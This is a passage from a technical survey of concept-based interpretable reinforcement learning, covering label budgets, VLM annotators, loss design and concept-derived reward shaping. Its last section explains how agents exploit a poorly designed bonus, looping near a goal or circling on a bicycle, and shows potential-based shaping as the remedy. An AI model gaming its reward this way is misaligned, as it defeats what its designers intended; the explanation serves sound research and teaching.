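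Most of the candidates were simple thresholds on positions and speeds, which Das and colleagues would probably reject as unrelated to the goal. A person could combine the two approaches by removing candidates that no expert finds meaningful and then letting the program choose among the rest. If too few concepts were left to separate the important states, the problem would show up as a high ε.

The program needs the value of every candidate concept in every sampled state before it can choose which to keep. In Pong, it kept 57 of 228 candidates. The simulator supplied the values automatically, but a human expert would have to label all 228 concepts, including the 171 that the program discarded.

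## Collecting labels from experts on a limited budget

After experts choose a list of concepts, someone has to record which ones hold in each state. Zabounidis and colleagues' method trains the concept predictor and the action selector together, so it needs correct concept values for every state the agent visits. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) ran a single-agent version in five small games and simulations, where it used between 1 and 15 million labels.

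A team of experts couldn't realistically supply a million labels. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024), crowd workers ticked the concepts that applied to each photograph, and the researchers expected 30 photographs to take about 40 minutes. At that speed, one person would need about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work, to produce a million labels, and less than seven hours to produce 300.

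LICORICE is a training method for budgets of a few hundred to a few thousand labels. Ye and colleagues count one label per state, regardless of how many concepts the expert labels in it. They used 12 concepts for DoorKey, such as the key's column and whether the door is open, so 300 labels meant 3,600 separate answers.

### How LICORICE spends its labels

The method alternates between learning concepts and learning to act. With the settings for DoorKey, it goes like this:

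1. Divide the 300 labels into two rounds of 150.
2. Run the current policy and keep each state it visits with a probability of 10%, until there are 1,500 unlabelled states.
3. Train five concept predictors from scratch on the labels collected so far, and score every unlabelled state by how much the five disagree about it.
4. Ask the annotator to label the 20 states with the highest scores. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the round's 150 labels are gone.
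5. Train the main concept predictor g on all the labels, then freeze it.
6. Train the action selector f on g's output with ordinary reinforcement learning, and start the next round from step 2 with the new policy.

The second round lets the annotator label states that the untrained agent rarely reached, such as those with the door open. Step 2 accepts states at random to avoid near-duplicates. Consecutive states differ by a single move, and accepting one in ten puts the accepted states about ten steps apart on average.

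For a concept with a fixed set of values, the disagreement score of a state s is

$$\alpha(s)=1-\max_{c}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\tilde g_i(s)=c]$$

where N is the number of predictors, g̃_i(s) is the answer of predictor i, and the bracket equals 1 if that answer is c and 0 otherwise. In words, the score is the share of predictors that did not give the most common answer. If three of the five predict "door open" and two predict "door shut", the score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. A unanimous vote gives 0. The key's column has six possible values, so there all five predictors can differ, which gives 0.8. For continuous concepts, such as the angle of a pole, LICORICE uses the variance of the five predictions instead.

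The five predictors can all be wrong even when the score is low, because they learned from the same labels and can share a mistake. LICORICE would then be unlikely to select the affected examples for labelling.

Boxing and Pong needed more rounds, and the action selector sometimes failed to move past what it had learned in the early ones. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a new selector from scratch at the end, with a penalty for differing too much from the old policy. The penalty keeps the agent in the kinds of states annotators have already labelled.

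### Results on five tasks

Ye and colleagues ran each method in five environments, five times with different random seeds. They compared LICORICE with three simpler ways to use the same labelling budget: labelling the first states the agent meets, choosing all the states at the start by disagreement, or labelling at random moments during training. The table shows whichever of these three earned the most reward. Rewards are percentages of what an agent earned when it received the correct concept values.

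| Environment | Labels | LICORICE: reward | LICORICE: concept error | Best simpler method: reward | Best simpler method: concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 100% | 0.02 | 36% | 0.10 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 99% | 5% | 89% | 27% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 99% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 100% | 5% | 96% | 14% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 100% | 24% | 98% | 54% |

PixelCartPole has continuous concepts, so its concept error is a mean squared error. In DynamicObstacles, where the agent crosses a tiny grid while avoiding two moving balls, a simpler method did just as well. The method with unlimited labels earned 97 to 100% in every environment, but it used at least 2,000 times as many labels.

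The comparison somewhat favours LICORICE. Ye and colleagues raised each budget until LICORICE reached 99% of the maximum reward, so the table shows how the rival methods performed with just enough labels for LICORICE to do well. With only 100 labels in DoorKey, the gaps between LICORICE and random labelling were much smaller, at 77% against 70% of the maximum reward and 26% against 30% concept error. Ye and colleagues also picked the number of rounds that gave the best results, whereas someone with 300 real labels has to choose it in advance.

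An agent can earn a high reward even when many of its concept values are wrong. In Pong, LICORICE already earned 99% of the maximum reward with 1,000 labels, but 65% of its concept values were incorrect. That figure overstates the problem, because Pong's concepts have between 88 and 704 possible values and near misses counted as errors, whereas in Boxing any value within five pixels counted as correct. Still, an expert who stopped labelling when the score levelled off would have had an agent that played well but gave unreliable reasons for its actions.

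Ye and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time in four of the environments to see which ones mattered. The figures are again shares of the maximum reward.

| Component removed | PixelCartPole | DoorKey | DynamicObstacles | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Repeated rounds | 53% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Random acceptance | 97% | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| Choice by disagreement | 91% | 82% | 58% | 99% |

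A different component had the largest effect in each of the first three environments. PixelCartPole needed several rounds, probably because a novice policy drops the pole early and never reaches the states that a good policy has to handle. DoorKey needed random acceptance; without it, the labelled states were far more alike. In Boxing, the reward hardly changed, but concept error rose from 5% to 14% with a single round.

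The 58% in DynamicObstacles may be unreliable. Its standard deviation over five runs was 53 points, which suggests that some runs failed completely while others succeeded. Concept error was zero whether or not disagreement was used to choose what to label, and the simple random method reached 98% with the same number of labels. Bad luck in policy training could explain much of the drop.

### Asking about one concept at a time

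LICORICE collects labels for every concept of a chosen state. A more selective method could collect a label for only the key's column and skip the other 11 concepts. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested labelling individual concepts for reward models, which score the answers of language models. Each label compared two answers on one of ten concepts, such as helpfulness.

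They compared several rules for choosing the question. Picking the pairs and concepts with the most uncertain predictions made little difference. The best rule was expected information gain, which estimates how much a label would reduce the model's uncertainty. Suppose four predictors all give "door open" a probability of 50%. The image may be ambiguous, and a label might be informative only about that one state. If two predictors give 95% and two give 5%, the average is again 50%, but at least two must be badly wrong. The expected gain is 0 bits in the first case and about 0.7 bits in the second. LICORICE's vote count can't distinguish these cases because it ignores how confident each predictor is.

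Choosing what to label by information gain improved concept accuracy faster than choosing at random, but accuracy on the overall preference was about the same under every selection rule. In Pong, too, more careful selection improved the concepts but barely changed the task score.

It is less clear whether asking about a single concept saves an expert's time, because the expert has to look at the state anyway, and that may take most of the effort. Such questions make the most sense when one concept is much harder to learn than the rest. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* directly compares image classifiers given a random 10% of all labels with classifiers given every label for a random 10% of images.

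### Vision-language models as annotators

A vision-language model gives text answers to questions about images, so it could replace the human labeller. Ye and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label the states that LICORICE selected.

| Environment | GPT-4o's labelling error | Reward with the smallest, middle and largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 30% | 71%, 74%, 83% |
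| DynamicObstacles | 13% | 27%, 93%, 88% |
| PixelCartPole | 0.24 | 6%, 7%, 6% |
| Boxing | about 80% | 34%, 23%, 22% |
| Pong | 87% | 0%, 0%, 13% |

With the largest budget, the agent earned 83% and 88% of the maximum in the two grid worlds and less than 25% in the other three environments. More labels helped steadily only in DoorKey. GPT-4o had trouble with exact pixel positions and with speeds, which take several frames to estimate. It also made mistakes on questions that look easy. In DoorKey, 38% of its answers about whether the door was open were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

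DoorKey allows a rough comparison of label quantity and quality. An agent trained on 300 GPT-4o labels earned 83% of the maximum reward, slightly more than the 77% earned by an agent trained on 100 perfect labels. But its concept error was 31%, about the same as GPT-4o's own, compared with 26% for the agent trained on perfect labels. Cheap labels may therefore be good enough for an agent that only has to act, but less suitable for one whose concepts people intend to read.

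These error rates come from an old model. In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to label camera images for a real robot arm that did kitchen tasks such as heating bread. A language model drafted the concepts, and the researchers removed any that were ambiguous, irrelevant or invisible to the camera. GPT-5.1 then answered yes or no for each concept in one frame in every 50, and the other 49 frames received the same labels. A small network learned to predict the concepts, and a decision tree used them to choose the robot's next skill, such as closing the microwave.

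Wen and colleagues measured how far the robot got through each task before it chose a wrong skill. The average was 85 to 95% in three tasks but 37% in coffee brewing, where the images are hardest to tell apart. When they replaced GPT-5.1's answers with scores from CLIP, an older model that rates how well an image matches a phrase, performance fell substantially in all four tasks. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also distinguishes these two kinds of machine label, similarity scores and answers to direct questions. Direct questions look clearly better for states like "bread inside microwave", because an image can match the phrase well even when the bread is beside the microwave. But the decision tree learned from expert demonstrations, so this is only indirect evidence for agents that learn by trial and error.

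Another option is to have a model write a labelling program. In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o listed useful features for three environments, including the Atari game *Skiing*, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote code to extract them from images that another program had divided into objects. The researchers generated the code 50 times and kept the version whose outputs matched those of the most other versions. A small network then learned to copy the code's output from 7,000 images per environment, because running the code would have been about 20,000 times slower. Agents trained on these features achieved scores close to those of an ordinary image-based agent.

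The network matched the code's labels with over 95% accuracy for most yes-or-no features, but those labels could be wrong. If the code labelled a tree as the skier, a network that repeated the error would be counted as correct. The good scores in the games suggest that the features were mostly sound, though the Pong results showed that game scores are a weak check on whether concepts are correct.

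*CDE* limits how much errors in the machine labels affect the agent. Its labels are masks, which mark the pixels that belong to an object such as a door handle. The agent's network has to reproduce the masks during training but never receives them as input, so a bad mask doesn't directly affect the agent's actions. When the masks came from a vision model, this worked better in four of five simulated robot tasks than giving the policy the masks as input.

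None of these projects repeats the LICORICE test with an annotator newer than GPT-4o. Rerunning it on the same five environments would be cheap and would show how much of GPT-4o's labelling error remains.

### Who did the labelling

Ye and colleagues describe their main experiments as assuming "perfect human annotation", but the labels came from the source code of three environments and the memory of the two Atari games, not from people. This is reasonable for testing an algorithm, since it separates the choice of states to label from the quality of the labels. It also means LICORICE's results are a best case for how it would perform with a human annotator.

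Most of this literature, including the work of Zabounidis and colleagues, relies on simulated annotators. Raman and colleagues describe a "potentially simulated" user who corrects concepts. Laguna and colleagues refer to human-annotated scores in one caption, but GPT-4o produced them. *ReCAP* (2026) acquires concept values one at a time, but still needs known correct values to check its reliability. The paper leaves feedback from human experts to future work.

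Studies in which real people gave agents other kinds of feedback give some indication of how many labels to expect. For *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023), one expert who knew the project well gave 341 labels. In the tests on real robots, 40 crowd workers gave 453 labels for a navigation task and 22 gave 200 for a pushing task, or roughly ten per worker. LICORICE needed a few hundred labels in grid worlds, which is within this range, but it needed 5,000 in Pong, even though Pong is a simple game.

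Evidence on fatigue is limited. Ye and colleagues mention it as a reason not to depend on people for millions of labels, but their experiments used simulated annotators and so couldn't measure it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows one way to do so. Its participants taught agents either with full demonstrations or by stepping in when necessary, and filled in NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about mental effort and other kinds of workload. A labelling study could use the same questionnaire and also repeat some early states at the end of each session, to see whether the labels get worse.

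### When annotators are unsure

The best evidence on labellers' doubt comes from *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023), which recruited 89 online crowd workers, who were not bird experts, to describe photographs of birds. Each person described two birds on 28 characteristics, such as wing colour and beak shape, giving 4,984 answers in total. Participants chose every option they found plausible and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. About half of the images were ones that the models usually got wrong.

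Collins and colleagues then checked calibration, or how well stated confidence matches accuracy. If someone gives 20 answers with 90% confidence and 14 are right, accuracy is 70% and the gap is 20 points. Most participants had small gaps, although the average looked better because many answers were easy zeros (hardly any bird is purple, for example). A few participants were very poorly calibrated. People tended to put small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and they chose 0 and 100 most often. The reference answers were averages for each species, so some apparent errors may be correct descriptions of an unusual photograph.

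Simpler scales take less time but are harder to interpret. The original annotators of these photographs had marked each characteristic as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". A researcher training on "probably" must decide whether it means 60% or 90%. The researcher must also decide which options the doubt covers, since someone who hesitates between a dagger-shaped and a pointed beak may be certain that it isn't rounded. Collins and colleagues found that both decisions affected how well a model used people's corrections, sometimes dramatically, and that spreading the doubt over every option could seriously hurt performance.

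Models trained only on definite labels performed poorly when people later gave uncertain corrections. Training on uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty made the models worse. Annotators also take substantially longer when they have to state probabilities.

### Choices for a labelling project

When people and machines share the labelling, it is usually better to give them different concepts than different states. In DynamicObstacles, GPT-4o misjudged the agent's column in 3% of states but the direction it faced in 20%, so a person could have labelled the direction and left the column to the model. To decide which concepts need a person, an expert can label 50 random states and compare the machine's labels with their own for each concept. This gives only a rough estimate, since with 5 errors in 50 states the true error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

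Having several people label every state reduces errors but uses up the budget faster. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, but a budget of 300 labels then covers only 100 states. In DoorKey, reducing the number of labelled states from 300 to 100 was enough to lower LICORICE's reward from 99% to 77%. Having two people label the same few dozen states at the start takes fewer labels. If they often disagree about a concept such as "near an obstacle", its definition probably needs work before anyone labels more.

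The quickest way to get a label is to ask an expert a yes-or-no question about a state. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021) also has people set up examples of a concept themselves, which takes longer but lets a good teacher pick informative cases. This is useful when the agent can't yet produce the examples. For instance, an expert can place the DoorKey agent beside an open door, providing states that the agent might not reach for thousands of runs. When a concept changes rarely, an annotator can label every frame in a recording by marking the moment of change, such as when the door opens. Most of those frames will be near-duplicates, so they add less variety than one would expect from their number.

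A project should ask experts for more labels when the agent starts to reach new kinds of states. LICORICE uses equal rounds fixed in advance, but a project could also label a small random sample after each stretch of training and request more labels if concept error has risen. The sample has to be random because states chosen for disagreement are harder than average and would make the predictor look worse than it is. These checks also use up part of the label budget. Ye and colleagues could measure concept error on every state of 100 test runs without expert labels because the simulator provided the correct ones, so their budgets leave out the labels that a project relying on human experts would need for these checks.

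Annotators may also change their minds about what a concept means. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) treats this as a normal part of labelling. Participants sorted examples into categories such as "fearful" and "surprised", saw the model retrain after each round, and could refine their definitions. If a definition changes between rounds, the old labels need to be rechecked, and it helps to have stored each one with the definition used at the time.

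"Unsure" should have its own label. Wen and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to output 0 when uncertain, which keeps the labels simple, but a 0 can then mean either "the bread is not in the microwave" or "the camera can't see the bread". A short reason for the uncertainty is also worth recording. CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays, marks some findings as uncertain, but Collins and colleagues point out that the mark doesn't show whether the doubt came from a person or from the process that extracted the labels.

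How to handle an uncertain label depends on why the annotator was unsure. If the annotator was tired or lacked the knowledge, someone else can answer, and training can skip that value until then. If the definition was vague, the researchers should clarify it. If the image doesn't show the answer, a probability such as 0.5 is the right label, because it trains the concept predictor to give a similar probability in the same situation.

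## Making the agent decide through labelled concepts

The most direct way to use concept labels is to build an agent that can act on nothing but the concepts. Its policy has the form

$$\pi(s)=f(g(s))$$

The action selector f receives only the output of the concept predictor g and returns a probability for each action. g is trained with the labels so that its outputs represent the experts' concepts, and f learns from reward which actions to choose given those outputs.

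### One decision in DoorKey

Suppose the agent is carrying the key and facing the locked door. This example uses invented numbers and a much simpler f than real agents have. The early layers of g extract shapes and colours from the image, and its last layer outputs three probabilities: 0.95 for "carrying the key", 0.90 for "facing the door" and 0.10 for "door open". The action selector then scores three actions:

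| Action | Formula | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 2 × carrying + 2 × facing − 4 × open | 3.3 | 84% |
| Step forward | 0.5 + 4 × open | 0.9 | 8% |
| Turn left | 1 | 1.0 | 8% |

A standard function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities. If g wrongly output 0.90 for "door open" when the door was shut, the first two scores would become 0.1 and 4.1, and the agent would have a 94% probability of stepping forward and bumping into the door. Ye and colleagues likewise found that changing only a trained DoorKey agent's value for whether the door was open changed its action.

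### The two parts of the loss

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a single number, the loss:

$$L=L_{RL}+\lambda L_C$$

L_RL is whatever the reinforcement-learning algorithm normally minimises. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called PPO, and the core of its loss is

$$L_{RL}=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat A\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

where Â, the advantage, measures how much better action a turned out than the agent expected from state s. If opening the door led to more reward than expected, Â is positive, and reducing the loss makes that action more likely next time. PPO also limits how far one update can change the policy.

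L_C is the sum of the errors on the individual concepts. The usual error for a yes-or-no concept is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that g assigned to the correct answer. In the example, the correct values are 1, 1 and 0, so the errors are 0.051, 0.105 and 0.105, or about 0.26 in total. If g had output 0.90 for "door open", that error alone would have been 2.30. g can learn from L_C even in the early runs of DoorKey, when the agent receives no reward.

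Concept errors count in the loss but not in the reward. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Niko Grupen's dissertation, explains that this is deliberate, because an agent that lost reward for every wrong prediction might learn to avoid states where concepts are hard to predict.

λ sets how much the concept errors count in training. Suppose reward pulls one weight in g by +0.2 and the labels pull it by −0.5. With λ = 0.1, the net pull is +0.15, so reward determines the direction. With λ = 1 it is −0.3, and with λ = 5 it is −2.3, so reward has little effect. With λ = 0, nothing in training ties the values in the middle layer to the concepts they are named after.

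Grupen and colleagues tested the effect of λ in three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments. In one, two agents cook and deliver tomato soup. In another, agents have to clean a river so that fruit will grow. The third is capture the flag. Each agent saw its own position and direction and a window of 5 × 5 squares around it. The concepts for the cooking game included where each agent was, whether it held a tomato, a dish or soup, and how many tomatoes were in the pot. Grupen and colleagues trained ten policies for each of nine values of λ, from 0.01 to 10, and compared them with PPO policies that had the same network but no concept loss.

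Up to λ = 0.5, the concept policies matched ordinary PPO. Above 0.75 their reward fell, and from 5 upwards it dropped to zero everywhere except in the basic kitchen, which has no obstacles. These thresholds are unlikely to carry over to other projects, because the balance also depends on reward scale and the number of concepts. For an image classifier, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* recommends values between 0.1 and 0.3. Smaller values improved task accuracy, and only the smallest made the concept predictions slightly worse. The dissertation suggests training an ordinary agent first to find out what score to expect, then trying several values of λ. Tracking concept error during this search is important because a very small λ can leave the score intact while the concept values stop matching the concepts they are named after.

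### A loss for each kind of concept

| Kind of concept | Example | Usual loss | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "The door is open" | Cross-entropy (the logarithm used above) | Common, easy states can dominate |
| Categorical | The key's column | Cross-entropy over all the options | A near miss can cost as much as a wild guess |
| Continuous | The angle of a pole | Squared error | Depends on the units |

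When a concept is rare, a predictor can be accurate without ever detecting it. If the door is open in 1% of states, for example, always predicting "shut" is right 99% of the time. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore used focal loss, which concentrates training on the states that g gets wrong. It multiplies the cross-entropy by a power of 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer. With the common power of 2, a state with p = 0.9 keeps only 1% of its ordinary loss, while a state with p = 0.1 keeps 81%.

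For a categorical concept, g can output one set of probabilities that add up to 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead describes splitting a concept with k options into k separate yes-or-no concepts. However, g could then output 90% for both column 2 and column 5.

When concepts of several kinds share one loss, those with larger numerical scales can dominate it. A position error of 10 pixels gives a squared error of 100, which would far outweigh the error on any yes-or-no concept, so designers need to rescale positions first or, as Ye and colleagues suggest, divide them into ranges. Squared error also works badly for angles, because it treats headings of 359° and 1° as 358° apart when they are only 2° apart. Using one minus the cosine of the difference instead avoids this.

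### Training the two halves together or in turn

Grupen and Zabounidis both used joint training, in which reward and labels update g at the same time. Reward can make g more accurate on the concepts that most affect the score. It can also make concept values match their names less closely, because f benefits from any extra information the values carry.

LICORICE instead alternates between training g and training f, keeping g frozen while f trains on reward. The two losses are never optimised together, so there is no λ to choose. But reward doesn't help train g, and f has to readjust whenever g changes. A third option is to train f on correct concept values from a simulator and connect g afterwards, but f may then handle g's mistakes badly because it wasn't trained on them.

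Whether training is joint or alternating seems to make little difference to the score. Both earned close to the maximum reward in the five environments that Ye and colleagues tried. In Grupen's dissertation, joint training performed about as well in the basic kitchen as a version in which reward could not change g. Alternating is therefore probably the better default when labels are scarce or when people will rely on the concept values. Joint training is simpler when a simulator can label every state automatically.

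### When the concepts leave something out

A strict bottleneck works only if the concepts contain everything the agent needs. Zabounidis and colleagues relax this with a residual path r, which passes unnamed numbers to the action selector alongside the concepts:

$$\pi(s)=f(g(s),\,r(s))$$

To discourage r from duplicating the concepts, they transformed the combined layer to make its values uncorrelated (whitening). They often whitened it only partially, because more thorough whitening made training less stable. Whitening also removes only linear relationships, so r could still contain a concept in a more complicated form.

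They compared the designs in their game of tag. The defending team has to tag the attackers or keep them away from a goal until time runs out. Only the defenders learned, while the attackers followed scripts that had them sweep left, sweep right or move at random. The defenders received everyone's position, speed and direction as numbers, not images. The five concepts were whether an opponent was within tagging range, the attackers' strategy, which opponent to pursue, and each opponent's relative direction and distance. The strict agents trained on all five, while the residual agents trained on the first three and had to get direction and distance through r.

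| Team size | Strict, five concepts | Residual, three concepts | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2 | 83% | 51% | 19% |
| 3 against 3 | 74% | 55% | 16% |
| 5 against 5 | 78% | 32% | 31% |

The figures are the defenders' win rates, averaged over two training runs with 100 test games each. In the two smaller games, some runs of the residual agents did about as well as the strict agents, and others did far worse.

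Direction and distance were the most important concepts. In the two-player game, a strict agent with only the other three concepts won 23% of the time, and adding a residual path raised this to 51%, recovering about half of the loss. A strict agent with only direction and distance won 80%. The more strategic concepts added little to the score, although they may still help a person follow the game.

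The agents without concepts could have worked out direction and distance from their input, but they got stuck driving in circles and tagging constantly. This suggests that the advantage came from the labels, which steered the network towards useful features, and not from the bottleneck itself. Testing an agent that predicted the same concepts as a side task would have separated the two explanations.

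Zabounidis and colleagues then ran the two-player policies on small wheeled robots without further training. In 20 games each, the strict agent won five (25%), the residual agent two (10%) and the agent without concepts seven (35%). These are too few wins to rank the agents reliably. But the strict agent's concept predictor clearly failed. Its squared error for opponents' direction rose from 0.10 in simulation to 3.48 on the robots. Always answering "straight ahead" would give an error of about 3.3 if opponents were equally likely to be in any direction. The agent's action selector still worked, since the agent won 95% of its games when given correct concept values during play.

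The paper also claims that concepts make training more stable and more sample-efficient. The evidence is learning curves from five runs per design in the two-player game. The strict agents' final win rates differed by only a few points between runs, but so did those of the agents without concepts, which won much less often. Sample efficiency here is measured in game steps, and the concept agents received correct labels throughout 10 million steps, so they learned from far more information per step. The claims are plausible, but they rest on one game and a weak baseline.

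Another way to guard against missing information is to train the concepts to preserve it. *Escaping Local Views* (2026), which discovers concepts for teams of agents, adds a loss that penalises errors in reconstructing the whole game state from the concepts. This avoids an unnamed side channel, but the concepts may store details that no decision requires.

### A network or a tree as the action selector

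A decision tree is easier to follow than a neural network. For example, one of its rules might be "if the door is shut and the agent is facing it with the key, open it." Ordinary gradient training doesn't work on a tree because its yes-or-no splits don't change gradually. A common solution is to train a neural network first and then fit a tree to its choices, as Delfosse and colleagues did for Atari games.

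The tree never copies the network perfectly. If it picks the network's action in 98% of states, an agent that takes 100 steps per run will choose a different action about twice per run, and a single different action can lead to states missing from the tree's training data. Trees also become unreadable as they grow. Three yes-or-no questions in a row lead to at most 8 outcomes, but ten lead to as many as 1,024. A neural selector makes sense while the concept list is still changing. A tree is more attractive once the list is short and settled, especially if someone has to approve the rules before the agent runs.

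### Predicting concepts on the side

When an agent predicts concepts only as a side task, the labels influence what its network represents without limiting what it can use.

*CDE* (Concept-Driven Exploration) uses this design because its labels are easy to obtain but often wrong. Given a task such as "open the microwave door", GPT-4 names the object for a vision-language model to mask. The loss is a weighted sum of the usual reinforcement-learning loss and the error in reproducing the mask. The mask error also serves as a bonus reward, so the robot explores views of the object that its network can't yet mask accurately.

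The only information the policy gets directly from the mask during training is whether the object is visible. It doesn't take the mask as an input image. If the mask covers enough pixels, the object counts as visible and the policy uses one internal representation. Otherwise it uses another, which helps it search when the object is outside the wrist camera's view. After training, the policy relies on its own predicted mask and no longer needs the vision-language model.

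To test the effect of bad labels, the researchers flipped random pixels in correct masks. Even when the masks were only 25% accurate, the robot succeeded at least 70% of the time on each of five simulated tasks. The success rate of an agent that received the masks as input dropped to 30% on one of those tasks. On a real robot arm, the policy lifted an object in 8 of 10 attempts.

Average success fell from 88% to 44% without the bonus reward, so the side task was not the main reason for these results. In the knob-turning task, the vision model's masks had almost no overlap with the correct ones, yet the method beat every alternative. The masks used in training may have been somewhat better, because the system tracked them from frame to frame, while the overlap test segmented each image separately. But if an agent can succeed with such poor labels, its success is weak evidence that it learned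 the named concept.

*HiMaCon* (2025) uses a side task with concepts that have no labels at all. It applies to imitation learning, in which a robot copies demonstrations instead of learning from reward. One network first assigns a list of numbers z to each moment of a demonstration. It learns to choose numbers that help predict one sensor from the others and that help predict how the scene will look when the current step is finished. The policy then has to predict both the demonstrated action a and these numbers:

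$$L=\lVert\hat a-a\rVert+\lambda\lVert\hat z-z\rVert$$

The side task raised the success rates of two policies on 90 simulated tasks, from 47% to 75% for ACT and from 75% to 90% for Diffusion Policy. On a real robot that puts cups into containers, the success rate rose from 53% to 73% when the objects were in new positions, and from 0% to 13% when the robot had to grasp two cups at once.

Much of this gain may come from having any rich target to predict. When the side task was to predict features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, ACT reached 72%, close to its result with the discovered concepts. Diffusion Policy reached only 79%, so the concepts helped more there. Moments that people assigned to the same sub-goal tended to have similar numbers, which might make the concepts easier to name later. But naming them wouldn't let people control this policy, because it doesn't compute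 its actions from the predicted concepts.

### Whether a bottleneck costs performance

Training rarely finds the best possible policy, and concept labels can make a good one easier to find, as they did in the game of tag. They can therefore improve an agent's performance even though the bottleneck itself can only limit which policies the agent can represent. The action selector can't use information that g discards, and a large enough unrestricted network could represent any policy that a bottleneck agent can.

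Performance suffers most clearly when the middle layer holds too little information. Raman and colleagues found that agents perform better when the concepts are the ones most relevant to their decisions. The tag agents' performance collapsed without direction and distance. The same pattern appears in layers without named concepts. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026) inserted narrow layers into agents for tasks ranging from CartPole to Atari games and simulated robots. Agents matched the unrestricted version only above a certain layer width.

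Most of the results suggesting that a good bottleneck lowers reward only slightly are weaker evidence than they first appear. Grupen's ordinary PPO agents had the same narrow layer as the concept agents, so the comparison measures the effect of the labels, not of the narrow layer. Ye and colleagues took their maximum reward from an agent that received correct concept values, so that maximum did not come from an unrestricted agent either. In PixelCartPole and Pong, though, it is the highest score the game allows, and their agents reached it, so the bottleneck did not lower reward there.

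Pravetz also compared the cluster-based Go agents with unrestricted ones. With PPO, the two performed about the same. With DQN, the cluster-based agent looked better, but only because the unrestricted agent was still making random exploratory moves during the test. The cluster-based agent also won every game against GnuGo, but GnuGo is such a weak opponent that a small loss in playing strength might not show.

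A bottleneck may even help when conditions change. *IronMan* (2026) restricted the visual information that reached a robot's action network and tested the robot in situations unlike its training. Every size of bottleneck beat the baseline's 73.4% success rate. A moderate one worked best, because tighter ones removed information the robot needed and looser ones let irrelevant details through. The result supports filtering out irrelevant detail, but these bottlenecks had no named concepts, so it doesn't show that an expert's list of concepts would work as well.

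For a new task, the only reliable way to find out how much the restriction lowers performance is to train an unrestricted agent as well. If the strict agent does clearly worse, its designers can give it correct concept values for a few test runs. A large improvement would point to errors in g, which more labels might fix. If the score barely changes, the concept list probably lacks something the task requires, or f hasn't learned to use the list.

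## Turning labelled concepts into reward

A concept predictor trained on labels can also influence an agent from the outside, as a detector that runs beside it during training. When it reports that the concept holds, the training program adds a bonus F to the task's own reward r:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+F(s,a,s')$$

Here s is the state before action a, and s′ is the state after it. The agent needs no concept layer, and a working detector can score millions of steps without further labels. Delfosse and colleagues rewarded agents for expert-chosen concepts in the Atari games *Kangaroo* and *Skiing*. For language models, the detector can take the model's internal features as input. The agent may learn to collect the bonus instead of doing what the expert wanted to encourage.

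### A bonus the agent can collect for ever

Suppose that reaching a goal pays 10 and ends the run, and that an expert has labelled the zone beside it "near the goal". To help the agent find its way, a designer pays 2 every time it enters the zone. The discount factor is 0.95. An agent that enters the zone and then reaches the goal earns 2 + 0.95 × 10 = 11.5. An agent that steps in and out of the zone for ever earns 2 on every other step:

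$$2+0.95^2\cdot 2+0.95^4\cdot 2+\cdots=\frac{2}{1-0.95^2}\approx 20.5$$

The loop yields nearly twice as much reward, so an agent that learns well will never reach the goal. The labels and the detector are correct in this example, so the fault lies entirely in how the designer turned the concept into reward.

A bonus below about 1.03 would fix this case by making the goal worth more than the loop. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit drops to 0.2, because later bonuses then count for more. Giving the bonus for every step inside the zone, not just for entering it, makes the problem worse, because standing still there forever would be worth 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40.

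Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with an agent that learned to ride a bicycle. The agent earned reward for progress towards the goal but received no penalty for riding away, so it circled its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on reward shaping.

Giving the bonus only once per run removes the loop but can still cause detours. If the goal is one step away, going straight there is worth 10, while going through the zone first is worth 11.5.

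### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids both problems. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is, and pays the agent for the discounted change in potential:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In the example, let Φ be 2 inside the zone and 0 everywhere else, including at the goal.

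| Move | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Enter the zone | 0.95 × 2 − 0 = 1.9 |
| Stay in the zone | 0.95 × 2 − 2 = −0.1 |
| Leave the zone | 0.95 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Step from the zone to the goal | 0.95 × 0 − 2 = −2 |

One trip in and out of the zone is now worth 1.9 + 0.95 × (−2) = 0, and so is any number of trips. Entering the zone and then reaching the goal is worth 1.9 + 0.95 × (10 − 2) = 9.5, the same as before the bonus.

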